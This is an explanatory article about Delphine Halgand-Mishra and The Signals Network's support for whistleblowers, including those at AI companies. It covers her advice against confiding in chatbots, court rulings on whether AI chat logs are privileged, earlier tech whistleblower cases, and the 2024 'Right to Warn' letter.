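# Delphine Halgand-Mishra on protecting whistleblowers at AI companies

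## Her career and how The Signals Network helps whistleblowers

Delphine Halgand-Mishra is the executive director of The Signals Network (TSN), a San Francisco nonprofit that has supported whistleblowers since 2017 with lawyers, therapists, security specialists and money. She previously worked in journalism and press freedom. Most of the people TSN helps have no connection to AI, but the staff of AI companies know things about their products that outsiders can't easily find out. Their protection became a public issue in June 2024, when a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees published an open letter asking for freedom to raise risks. Halgand-Mishra has written little on the subject, so her views must be pieced together from panel remarks, letters, interviews, TSN's general work for whistleblowers, and one 2026 article that advises whistleblowers to stay away from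 chatbots.

A whistleblower is a person who discloses wrongdoing or danger, usually learned at work, to a regulator, the press or the public. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of a company; most insiders never blow the whistle. Retaliation is punishment for speaking up, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or blacklisting. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids retaliation for it. Companies also use contracts to keep people quiet. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing a company's confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts.

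### From economics reporting to The Signals Network

Halgand-Mishra earned a master's degree in journalism at Sciences Po in Paris. She covered macroeconomics and international politics for French publications including Le Monde, Les Echos and L'Express, and worked as press attaché at the French embassy in Washington. She then spent six years as North America director of Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom group. According to *Executive Director*, her official biography at The Signals Network, she received the James W. Foley American Hostage Freedom Award in 2017 for helping American journalists detained abroad.

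She moved to working with whistleblowers because of the case of Jeffrey Sterling, an imprisoned CIA whistleblower. At Reporters Without Borders, she had worked closely with his family and tried to draw attention to his treatment. "And nobody cared," she recalled in *A New Collaboration Sets a Higher Bar for Working with Whistleblowers*, a 2018 article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network. By then she was running TSN. Its founder, the entrepreneur Gilles Raymond, had provided about $300,000 in seed money after the sale of his news company, News Republic, for $57 million.

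### What the support consists of

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has seen test results that contradict his employer's public statements and has told nobody outside the company. He hears of TSN and wants to write to it.

He should make first contact from his own phone or computer, over the encrypted app Signal or from a ProtonMail account. In *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which publishes guidance for AI insiders, rules out using work email, devices or networks for first contact. The message should include a short timeline, the kind of help he needs and his goal, with no documents attached. AIWI doesn't explain why he shouldn't attach documents, but a likely reason is that an engineer who sends confidential files before a lawyer has looked at his NDA may already have broken it. He can stay anonymous at this stage and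 doesn't need his own lawyer.

Writing to The Signals Network (TSN) doesn't make a whistleblower its client. In *How we support whistleblowers*, TSN warns that it represents nobody until both sides have a signed retainer agreement. Attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's confidential talks with a lawyer out of court, covers TSN's clients when they seek legal advice. TSN promises confidentiality for everything else, but that gives weaker protection against a subpoena.

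If The Signals Network (TSN) takes on a whistleblower, its in-house lawyers assess the claim and the risks of talking to the press, or find outside counsel. TSN's *2024 in review* reports that the group found pro bono support for over 70% of its clients that year.

TSN offers therapy because whistleblowers asked for it. Halgand-Mishra told GIJN that when the founders consulted whistleblowers before the launch, they were surprised to hear that psychological support was a need nobody was meeting. She now teaches this part of the work to journalists. At the Global Investigative Journalism Conference in November 2025, Halgand-Mishra (2025) showed slides with a script for answering a source who writes on Signal that he is having suicidal thoughts. The reporter should address the thoughts directly, thank him for sharing them, get him on the phone as soon as possible and point him to a therapist.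 In ordinary interviews, she advises reporters to ask permission before each subject and offer a pause when the source is upset. They should also repeat the story back, because stressed people often tell things out of order, according to GIJN's *Expert Advice to Keep Your Sources and Whistleblowers Safe*.

Security specialists then look at the engineer's devices, accounts and home. A few clients need more protection. "I can't tell you who we put in a safe house this week," Halgand-Mishra wrote in a letter to supporters, *I can't tell you what I'm working on* (2025). Most AI insiders would presumably never need a safe house and would be more likely to need money.

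That comes from TSN's Whistleblower Protection Fund, which can pay for lawyers, court fees, temporary relocation, security, mental health care and living expenses. AIWI says the application takes one or two days and that the fund prefers to cover costs the applicant hasn't yet incurred. It doesn't cover long-term living expenses, so it can support the engineer between jobs but can't replace his salary. The sums are small. The Signals Network's *EPIC Support to Whistleblowers* (2025) reports that TSN gave direct financial help to 13 people in 2024, and the 2023 edition put a year's payments at $100,000. Finally, TSN looks for jobs, fellowships or business openings for people whose old industry may no longer hire them.

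Of the 79 people TSN supported in 2025, all but one, a former commander in a California sheriff's office, stayed anonymous. That secrecy is the point of the service, but it leaves outsiders with little besides TSN's word for how good the service is.

### Who qualifies

In 2018, the engineer would have had to wait until a story was published to get active support from TSN. TSN's first project was a joint call for tips about the misuse of data, run with five newsrooms that included Die Zeit and The Intercept. Before publication, TSN supplied only encrypted channels and a list of pro bono lawyers. Halgand-Mishra told GIJN that she wanted to preserve the source's privileged relationship with journalist and lawyer, and that TSN did not want to be "a potential weakness in any legal case".

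TSN's earlier descriptions of itself reflected the old rule. In a profile on the job site Idealist that seems to date from about 2022, it spoke of protecting whistleblowers "who contribute to published reports of wrongdoing". *The Signals Network (International)*, an undated entry in Whistleblowing International Network's directory of similar groups, describes TSN as supporting people who "have shared" information with the press. TSN's current definition of a whistleblower is wider and includes anyone who has publicly disclosed a threat to the public interest that they learned of through work, "or is thinking of disclosing" one. AIWI likewise tells AI insiders that TSN specialises in helping people prepare from the start, and supports them at any stage.

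In practice, the policy has changed. *Impact Report 2025* (2026) describes how The Signals Network (TSN) helps people decide whether to act, wait or drop the idea, which it could not do for clients whose stories were already in print. The official wording doesn't yet reflect the change. The same report still describes a "selected group" of clients who have contributed to published reports, while also promising help to people who are still deciding. The earlier policy was also less strict than it sounds, because TSN's programme already included teaching workers their rights before they decided whether to come forward. The rule most likely loosened gradually after 2018.

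The audience for a disclosure has also widened. In its 2023 leaflet, TSN described its clients as people who share information with the press. In the 2025 edition, it changed this to "the press and/or regulators". This may matter just as much to AI insiders, because an engineer with a technical safety concern may well prefer a regulator to a newspaper. However, Halgand-Mishra still mentions only the press in her slides from November 2025.

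None of this amounts to an entitlement. TSN judges each case separately and warns that no whistleblower can rely on its help in advance.

### Rising demand, flat capacity

In November 2025, Halgand-Mishra presented figures showing that The Signals Network (TSN) received 151 requests and supported 40 people in 2024, and had received 443 requests and supported 77 people by that point in 2025. TSN has since published full-year 2025 totals of 556 requests and 79 people supported. The increase from 151 to 556 is the 268% rise in contacts that she cites in her chatbot article. Figures for 2023 and the first half of 2025 come from TSN's *289% increase in 2025!* (2025).

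| Period | Requests | People supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 102 | 45 | 44% |
| 2024 | 151 | 40 | 26% |
| January to June 2025 | 249 | 56 | 22% |
| 2025, up to her November talk | 443 | 77 | 17% |
| 2025, full year | 556 | 79 | 14% |

The share of requests that led to support appears lower in the second half of 2025 than the yearly share. TSN received 307 requests in those six months, and its count of supported people rose by 23, about one for every thirteen requests. Staff were also still helping existing clients, since some cases last for months. In April 2025 the protection fund was nearly empty, and TSN considered cutting its programme and team before donors stepped in.

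Halgand-Mishra's slides give the annual budget as $1 million. The budget in The Signals Network's report for July 2025 to June 2026 is lower, with revenue of $856,000 and expenses of $738,000. Staff and consultants account for $580,000 of the expenses. The Whistleblower Protection Program gets $105,000, or roughly $1,300 for each person supported in 2025. That would pay for a few hours of a good employment lawyer's time, so the organization depends on lawyers who work for free. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

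The totals include strong cases, problems outside TSN's remit and people who wrote once and never replied, so the falling share doesn't show that TSN turned away deserving people. Someone referred once to a therapist and someone who spent a month in a safe house can each count as one person supported. The numbers also don't measure whether clients kept their jobs, avoided lawsuits or got the wrongdoing stopped, which an insider deciding whether to come forward would most like to know.

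These figures are also a poor guide to AI. Technology workers made up 35% of TSN's clients in 2024, or about 14 people. For 2025, TSN's *2025 in focus* puts "tech and tech-AI" together at 11%, or about nine people. Unless TSN changed its categories, it supported fewer technology insiders in 2025 even though its total number of clients nearly doubled, and only some of those nine can have worked on AI. Government workers were the largest group listed, at 26%. In *Why requests from would-be whistleblowers are surging*, Sandrine Rastello of TSN suggests that the rise comes from greater public awareness of whistleblowing, the political climate in the United States and elsewhere, and referrals from AI chatbots.

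Requests for help have kept increasing. The Signals Network (TSN) received 220 in the first quarter of 2026 and said in *This is a wake up call* (2026) that its team could not help everyone who asked. A later newsletter, listed on the *TSN Blog*, reports 420 requests in six months.

### Her warning about chatbots

Several of those newcomers came to TSN because ChatGPT had recommended it. In *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), Halgand-Mishra is glad of the recognition but worries about what these people typed to get the recommendation, and whether they had treated the chatbot as a lawyer or therapist. She tells whistleblowers to share nothing sensitive with a chatbot, use encrypted apps such as Signal, and talk to an expert lawyer.

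She bases part of her case on a Stanford study of privacy policies, which she reports fairly. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six companies appear to train their models on users' chats by default. The "appear" matters a little because Amazon's written policies didn't address this, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot's interface. Most of the policies date from May 2025, so an insider would now have to check the current versions. The finding also covers only consumer accounts, since companies typically leave business customers' chats out of training. Several of the six let consumers opt out.

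Stored chats that a person can look up are probably a much greater danger to a whistleblower than training. His employer is unlikely to find him through a model that has absorbed his conversation along with millions of others. King and colleagues have findings on stored chats that Halgand-Mishra could have used but didn't. All six companies appear to keep some chat data indefinitely. Anthropic's retention period was thirty days for users who opted out of training and five years for the rest. Google and OpenAI use human reviewers, and Google asks users not to enter confidential information. Contract workers reviewing chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifiable details, and the reporters identified at least one user. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users now allege, in a proposed class action, that outside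 companies review millions of conversations without consent. No court has ruled on the allegation.

Halgand-Mishra also says that a colleague posed as a whistleblower and asked ChatGPT whether she could safely discuss her case there. The reply included a warning that OpenAI might store and review the conversation, and that the chat was not a secure channel for whistleblowing. A chatbot's output proves little about its maker's data practices, and the policies are better evidence.

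She also fears that companies will ask courts for a whistleblower's AI logs, as happened in a copyright lawsuit in which a US federal court ordered OpenAI to produce user logs. She takes the argument from Dave Jochnowitz, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. He told Rastello in a February 2026 interview for *Why Whistleblowers Should be Wary of AI* that judges were learning to treat prompts and answers as documents, like emails or letters. In the worst case he described, whistleblowers lose privilege and have to give the company everything they ever typed, including doubts they would have told only a lawyer. A copyright suit against an AI developer is quite different from an employer looking for a leaker, but once a record exists, the other side can ask the AI company or the whistleblower for it.

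Whether he could refuse is unsettled. That same month Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. The defendant had a sympathetic case. Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) reports that Heppner was preparing for litigation, had given Claude information from his lawyers, and intended to share the results with them, which he did. Rakoff rejected both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, which shields material prepared for a lawsuit. He reasoned that Claude is not an attorney. According to the law firm O'Melveny, he found it a "closer call" whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but held that Heppner had used Claude without his lawyers' direction and that giving them the output afterwards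 could not make up for this.

Other judges have ruled the other way. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also in February 2026, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan shielded the ChatGPT use of a plaintiff who was representing herself. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Tool or Third Party?* contrasts the two decisions. By April, *2 Discovery Rulings Break With Heppner On AI Privilege Issue* (Dunn, 2026) had described two rulings that departed from Rakoff's. In June, the Israeli business paper Globes reported that a Texas court had extended privilege to ChatGPT consultations in a commercial dispute (Gil, 2026, *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*).

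Halgand-Mishra wrote that such logs "would not necessarily be protected". Her caution is appropriate because the rulings are divided. An insider who is still wondering what to do may be in a weaker position than either Heppner or the Michigan plaintiff. He has no lawyer yet and isn't anticipating a lawsuit, so both kinds of protection would be harder to claim.

Halgand-Mishra says she keeps thinking of an example from the mid-2000s, when Yahoo helped the Chinese government identify Chinese users and activists. The authorities then imprisoned them, and Congress held hearings. An engineer in California faces nothing as serious from his employer, but in both cases a company that holds the record can come under pressure to give it up, and AI companies hold far more about a person than an email address.

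Staff of AI companies face a further problem, which her article doesn't mention. An OpenAI engineer who asks ChatGPT about his rights, or a Google engineer who asks Gemini, is typing into his employer's product. A government had to get users' data from Yahoo, and a litigant needs a judge's order, but the company that might retaliate against the engineer already has his conversation on its own servers. Internal rules may forbid anyone to look at it, but he would be risking his career on those rules being followed. A work account is no safer, even if its chats are exempt from training, because the employer controls it. And if he describes what he has seen to a rival's chatbot, he has arguably passed confidential information to a competitor, which his NDA forbids.

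Her blanket rule goes somewhat beyond her evidence, almost all of which concerns chatbots that run on a company's servers. A model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer sends no chats to anyone. She concedes that "potentially safer platforms" are appearing, but still prefers a lawyer. Her simple rule is probably the right advice for the general public, because few frightened people will set up a private model correctly.

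There may not be enough human experts available. TSN took on about one in seven of the people who wrote to it in 2025. Jochnowitz suggests sending the story to fifteen whistleblower attorneys. He says most will do a first assessment for free and call back if the claim is good. That should work for an engineer who has evidence of fraud, but one who has seen a danger that breaks no law may not have a claim for them to assess.

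## What earlier tech whistleblowers' cases show

In *The Facebook Files, One year later*, Halgand-Mishra and Tyler Shultz conclude that Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook mattered. Haugen, a data scientist, had given internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and to The Wall Street Journal, whose reporter Jeff Horwitz broke the story in September 2021. The next month she told a Senate committee that Facebook's leaders knew how to make their products safer and had chosen profit instead. Facebook replied that the documents gave a false picture. Shultz had helped expose fraud at the blood-testing startup Theranos and now sits on TSN's board.

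They find the most change in Europe. Haugen testified to the UK Parliament while it was writing the Online Safety Bill, and to the European Parliament while the EU was considering the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. After the EU adopted the DSA, she advised a parliamentary committee on how to implement and fund it. US lawmakers introduced bills based on her recommendations, but none had become law a year after her testimony.

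Halgand-Mishra and Shultz offer less evidence for their second claim, that Haugen advanced justice. Their main example of an inquiry that cited her revelations is a London coroner's 2022 finding that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl. But they write only that the finding "calls to mind" Haugen's testimony and that she had met Molly's father to offer support. They don't show that the coroner relied on her documents. Finally, they credit her with standing up for other whistleblowers, including two TSN clients, Daniel Motaung and Mark MacGann.

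They ask for very little, writing that "change is possible when we stand with those who speak out" but proposing no law. *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* (2024), by The Signals Network's legal team, is more specific. It calls for free confidential legal advice for tech workers, limits on NDAs, and protection for people who go to the press.

Haugen had an easier time than most whistleblowers, including those TSN supported. In her memoir, she recalls that her lawyers briefed the Senate committee before the stories ran. She told the New Statesman that she met little blowback afterwards, which she attributed to how few people outside Facebook like the company.

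### Mark MacGann and Uber

MacGann was Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 2014 to 2016. In early 2022 he gave The Guardian more than 124,000 company records, which it shared with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The stories published that July described how Uber broke local transport laws, courted politicians in private, and used a "kill switch" to keep police from its data during raids. ICIJ's *Ex-Uber lobbyist Mark MacGann comes forward as source of the Uber Files* reports that he had himself asked political leaders for favours and joined discussions of the kill switch, on what he said were management's orders. He told The Guardian that he was "partly responsible".

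On the day the press named MacGann, Uber's lawyers threatened to sue him under a confidentiality clause that carried a fine of €30,000 for each day of breach, counted from January. In the Nieman Reports interview *‘I Felt That I Had to Correct the Record’*, he puts the total at over €40 million, though six months at that rate comes to less than €6 million, which would still ruin most people. Uber had not withdrawn the threat when he gave the interview. He credits reporters with holding the company back by warning that a lawsuit would be front-page news.

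Uber also attacked MacGann's motives. A spokeswoman said he had blown the whistle only after the company paid him €550,000 to settle a dispute over a bonus. He answered that he had first contacted The Guardian five months before the settlement.

MacGann had already handed over the files when the Guardian introduced him to lawyers and support groups, on the day it was about to name him. He chose TSN, which dealt with the press for him. Jennifer Gibson, its legal director at the time, led the work. MacGann now says he should have hired his own lawyer earlier, even though the journalists feared leaks.

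TSN's most visible success for MacGann came in October 2022. The European Parliament's employment committee planned to have him testify on a panel with Uber's EU policy director, and he threatened to pull out. TSN wrote to the member leading the hearing that the arrangement added to MacGann's legal risk and exposed him to "additional, unnecessary, trauma". According to ICIJ's *‘We co-opted democracy,’ Uber Files whistleblower tells European Parliament*, the member's office then put the two on separate panels. MacGann got a standing ovation. He later testified to Dutch and French lawmakers, and TSN's *Uber Files whistleblower testifies to French, Dutch lawmakers* has a photograph of Halgand-Mishra beside him at the French hearing.

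### Daniel Motaung and Facebook's moderators in Kenya

Motaung, a South African graduate, moved to Nairobi in 2019 to work for Sama, an outsourcing company that moderated Facebook posts from sub-Saharan Africa. Sama didn't tell him what he would be watching until he had arrived and signed an NDA. TIME's *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022) reported that moderators viewed murders, rapes and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour, and had 50 seconds to decide on each item.

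That July, Motaung led more than 100 colleagues in petitioning for double pay and threatening to strike. Sama suspended and then fired him, alleging that he had bullied colleagues and endangered its relationship with Facebook. He called the bullying charge ridiculous. He lost his work permit and had three weeks to leave Kenya. Sama denies that there was a strike and says it paid moderators triple the Kenyan minimum wage. Sama fired him more than two years before he appeared in TIME, so it punished him for organising at work, not for speaking to the press.

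People vs Big Tech, a campaign group, says Motaung now has post-traumatic stress disorder. The Signals Network (TSN) gave psychological and legal support to the whistleblowers in Perrigo's story. In a TSN leaflet (2023), Motaung says this support let him speak out and that he "began to live again". TSN's own leaflet is unlikely to feature dissatisfied clients, but Motaung has credited TSN under his own name, which few of its clients can do.

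In May 2022 Motaung sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting. TIME reported that the companies' lawyers asked for a gag order the following month and that the judge declined to impose one immediately. More than 80 groups and public figures, including TSN and Haugen, urged Meta to drop the request. Meta then argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, and lost in February 2023 and again on appeal in September 2024. Meanwhile Meta had closed the Nairobi operation, eliminating over 200 jobs, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws. About 185 moderators brought a second suit, for $1.6 billion.

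allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026) reports that the court was due to rule in February 2026 but postponed its decision. The dispute was still going in November, when Ngugi (2026) reported on it in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. In its first four years, Motaung's lawsuit mainly established that a Kenyan court could hear it.

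### Anika Collier Navaroli and Twitter

Navaroli, who had worked on safety policy at Twitter, gave evidence to the House committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Drew Harwell told her story in The Washington Post in September 2022. In February 2023 she told the House Oversight Committee that Twitter had "bent and broke" its own rules before the attack, and that such violence would recur unless lawmakers regulated social media better. The committee had called that hearing to examine Twitter's suppression of a news story about Hunter Biden's laptop.

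TSN represented her, and she says in its leaflet that her "truth-telling journey" would have been impossible without its help. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, he released internal messages, known as the Twitter Files, without removing her name. (TSN dates the release to December 2023, but its footnotes cite news coverage from December 2022.) Strangers published her private details and sent death threats, and her former colleague Yoel Roth had to flee his home. TSN's legal team doesn't credit her testimony with any change in the law.

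### What Tyler Shultz would do differently

Most of the Theranos story happened before TSN existed, so the company collapsed without TSN's help. Shultz joined Theranos as a research engineer soon after college and noticed serious quality-control failures in its blood tests. He raised them internally, met hostility and resigned after eight months, as he recounts in Global Jesuit Case Series' *The Theranos Whistleblower*. He then became a source for John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal, who exposed the fraud in 2015. Theranos used the NDAs that Shultz and his colleague Erika Cheung had signed to threaten them with lawsuits and financial ruin.

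In *Deciding to Blow the Whistle*, from The Signals Network (TSN), Shultz says the main thing he would do differently is work with a lawyer. He had no long-term strategy and was "incredibly reactive". He advises people to try first to prove themselves wrong, then to raise the concern internally, and to look for a lawyer or a group like TSN if the company ignores or punishes them. He also warns them not to start unless they can carry on for as long as it takes. Shultz is a TSN director, so he can be expected to recommend it, but MacGann also regrets not working with a lawyer and has since joined the board of a different support group.

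Shultz thinks NDAs have gotten worse since his time. He says some large private companies in Silicon Valley now make employees waive whistleblower rewards or get permission before speaking to a regulator. He calls such terms "blatantly illegal".

### Advice an AI employee could take from these cases

Halgand-Mishra says outright that whistleblowers should talk to an expert lawyer. The cases suggest that they should do so before talking to a journalist, though this is an inference. MacGann met TSN when his name was about to come out, too late to choose what to hand over or how.

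She also says whistleblowers need psychological support, and trains reporters to expect distress. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, cite independent research on 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Motaung's illness is a poor guide for an engineer, because the videos he watched harmed him before he spoke up. It may be a better guide for contractors who label data for AI companies, work that Sama also does.

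She and Shultz write that whistleblowing can be lonely, and they praise the "collective voice" of people who have done it, meaning the support whistleblowers give each other after coming forward. Whether an AI employee should recruit colleagues beforehand is a separate question, and Motaung's case gives reasons for and against doing so. He told his co-workers that each of them was expendable alone. But a group protects its members only while they stay together, and after Sama called them in one at a time, many withdrew their signatures and he lost his job as the leader.

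The need to plan for money and work is also an inference, since her article with Shultz discusses neither. Shultz discusses both elsewhere and says many whistleblowers never work again. Of the 30 people Beri and Baker studied, between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample leaves out people who were ignored, and the rates for ordinary AI employees could be quite different. Winning in court may not help much. According to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won both of his legal cases and about £10,000 but is still unemployed.

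Staying anonymous avoids some of these consequences. AIWI counts sixteen anonymous disclosures from AI and big tech companies between March 2025 and February 2026. One concerned OpenAI's security team, which had reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff email and Slack messages and used it to look for leakers by working out who could have seen the leaked information.

### Theranos broke the law

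The comparison with AI has a serious weakness because the earlier cases rested on existing law. Theranos committed fraud by selling blood tests that didn't work, Uber operated where it had no permission to, and Motaung's claims rest on Kenya's constitution. But an AI engineer who thinks his company tested a dangerous model too hastily may be unable to name any law it broke. Beri and Baker expect this problem even where AI rules exist, because it may be hard to tell before a system's release whether it counts as high-risk.

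Shultz's first piece of advice is also harder to follow in AI. He could look for evidence that the blood tests worked, but an engineer who fears what a future model might do can't check that forecast in the same way.

Haugen's and Navaroli's cases are closer matches. A feed that favours divisive posts, or a platform that bends its own rules, can do great harm without clearly breaking a law. Olesen (2026) uses Haugen's case in the journal Organization to argue that society increasingly depends on insiders to reveal hidden algorithmic practices. Haugen partly got around this gap in the law by going to the SEC, which regulates what companies tell investors. An engineer might be able to do the same if test results contradict the employer's public statements, but not if the employer has made no public commitments.

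### Attention without new laws

Critics doubt that tech disclosures change much. In November 2021 the German broadcaster DW judged that most had "fizzled without having any real legal impact". Brittany Kaiser, who had exposed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested Facebook data to sway elections, told DW that there were now hundreds of Cambridge Analyticas. Commonweal, an American magazine, observed that Haugen probably did Facebook less measurable damage than a six-hour outage that same week, which cost the company $13 million an hour in advertising. Valmassoi, in *MacGann’s testimony stung Uber, but will it make any difference?*, argued that the revelations would achieve little if the platform lobby kept winning the legislative fight.

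DW's verdict came only weeks after Haugen's testimony, and her lawyer, John Tye, told DW that laws take time. The EU and Britain have since passed the DSA and the Online Safety Act. AIWI says that Haugen's testimony "directly shaped" both, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Legislators were already working on both laws when she testified, and the European Commission had proposed the DSA in December 2020. She may well have strengthened the laws or sped them up. The same goes for MacGann and the EU's Platform Work Directive, on the rights of gig workers. The European Parliament was already debating it when he spoke, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

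Vera Jourova, then a vice-president of the European Commission, told journalists that without scandals like Cambridge Analytica "we wouldn't be able to convince people that regulation is ...". Bloch-Wehba (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, finds that leaks have become lawmakers' de facto source of crucial information about tech companies. She considers this source incomplete because insiders select what to disclose and companies choose whether to respond. She wants systematic transparency rules as well as broader protection for whistleblowers.

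The evidence for Halgand-Mishra's claim that Haugen made a difference is therefore strongest in Europe, where she reached legislators who were already considering a draft law. An AI insider would probably also have the most influence on a legislature that is already writing AI rules.

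## The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter and her comments on AI insiders

On 19 April 2024, Halgand-Mishra moderated a panel with Haugen and Shultz on how journalists should prepare for whistleblowers from AI companies. The Signals Network (TSN) organised the panel at the International Journalism Festival in Perugia, Italy. Halgand-Mishra said she was certain that what people would learn about AI companies "will come from insiders, from whistleblowers", the only remark of hers quoted in TSN's *TSN discusses how journalists can prepare for A.I. whistleblowers*.

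Her prediction is too strong if taken literally, because AI companies publish a lot about their own models and outsiders can test any model on the market. The Stanford privacy researchers learned a good deal about six companies just by reading their policies. The prediction is more convincing for unreleased models. Transformer's late-2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that many of the worst risks could appear while a company is still using a model internally, when only its staff can see them.

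### The panel's case for insiders

Shultz argued that as technology advances, companies know more and more that their users and patients don't, and that exposing this takes an insider with special knowledge. Billy Perrigo, the TIME reporter who told Motaung's story, added that fewer people understand the systems as they become more complex. This also makes it harder for an insider to stay anonymous, because if only a dozen people could have understood a leaked test result, the employer has few people to suspect.

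Haugen said most journalists hesitate to bring in a lawyer because they don't want an outsider to jeopardise their reporting, which is roughly what happened to MacGann. She also distrusts the incentives of lawyers who work on contingency, taking a share of whatever the client wins. Such a lawyer may try to maximise the payout, whereas TSN doesn't work on contingency and can consider what else the client needs. The difference matters most when an AI danger breaks no law, since there may be no payout to share.

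TSN's legal director, Jennifer Gibson, warned that tech workers had become more afraid to speak out, partly because they worried that employers were watching them with new AI tools. "That's going to get worse with A.I.," she said. In TSN's account, she cited research without naming it, but the later report that OpenAI used ChatGPT to look for leakers supports her.

None of the five speakers came from an AI lab, and all had worked with or for TSN, so the panel was unlikely to produce much disagreement. A couple of weeks later, Perrigo wrote in a post, *How to Prepare for the AI Whistleblowers*, that no big whistleblower had yet emerged from a leading AI company. He felt as he had in the summer of 2021, just before Haugen came forward. He expected that someone would eventually speak out despite intimidating NDAs, ostracism and intense publicity.

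### OpenAI's exit agreements

The next major disclosure was about the NDAs themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly forecasting how AI would develop. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. On 11 May he added in a comment that he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, giving up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

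The equity had vested, meaning he had already earned it. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that permanently barred them from criticising the company or doing anything that might damage its finances or reputation. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose vested equity. Signers also couldn't reveal that the agreement existed, so they couldn't warn colleagues who were about to leave. The threat of losing equity for not signing appears to have been in place since 2017.

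Kelsey Piper of Vox exposed the terms on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known the agreements contained such a threat. Vox then reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it.

OpenAI also told former staff in a memo that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. If that is right, Kokotajlo didn't lose his, but he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign. The company promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people who had already signed, unless the obligation was mutual. AIWI counts five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, while a LessWrong post estimates that more than 500 may have signed. The gap doesn't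 prove much, since most people have no reason to announce their release.

Halgand-Mishra's prediction had come true within about a month, in that the public learned of the agreements because an insider, Kokotajlo, refused to sign one. But he had revealed only a contract, and nothing about whether OpenAI's models were dangerous. He said he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, which OpenAI's concessions on disparagement didn't lift.

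### The letter of 4 June

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, but all four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still working at either company. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

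The signatories worried about risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to the loss of control of AI systems, which they said could end in human extinction. They argued that AI companies have a lot of information about these risks that the public doesn't, with only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except their employer.

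They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections don't solve this problem because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. The Theranos case is a poor guide to AI for the same reason.

The letter asks AI companies to commit to four things:

1. They won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and won't punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other benefits.
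2. They will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They won't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

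The last of these would require the most of a company. The signatories want staff to be free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists. They accept that staff should use such a process first once there is one, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But they don't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. An engineer and his employer would probably disagree about both, and the engineer would have to act before anyone settled the question. Transformer, which favours stronger protection, concedes that executives have good reason to fear letting staff freely release trade secrets in the name of whistleblowing.

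All four requests are also for voluntary promises. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the group for free, compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools. He discussed how far such a right might extend in *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (2024), a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare.

### OpenAI's reply and the critics

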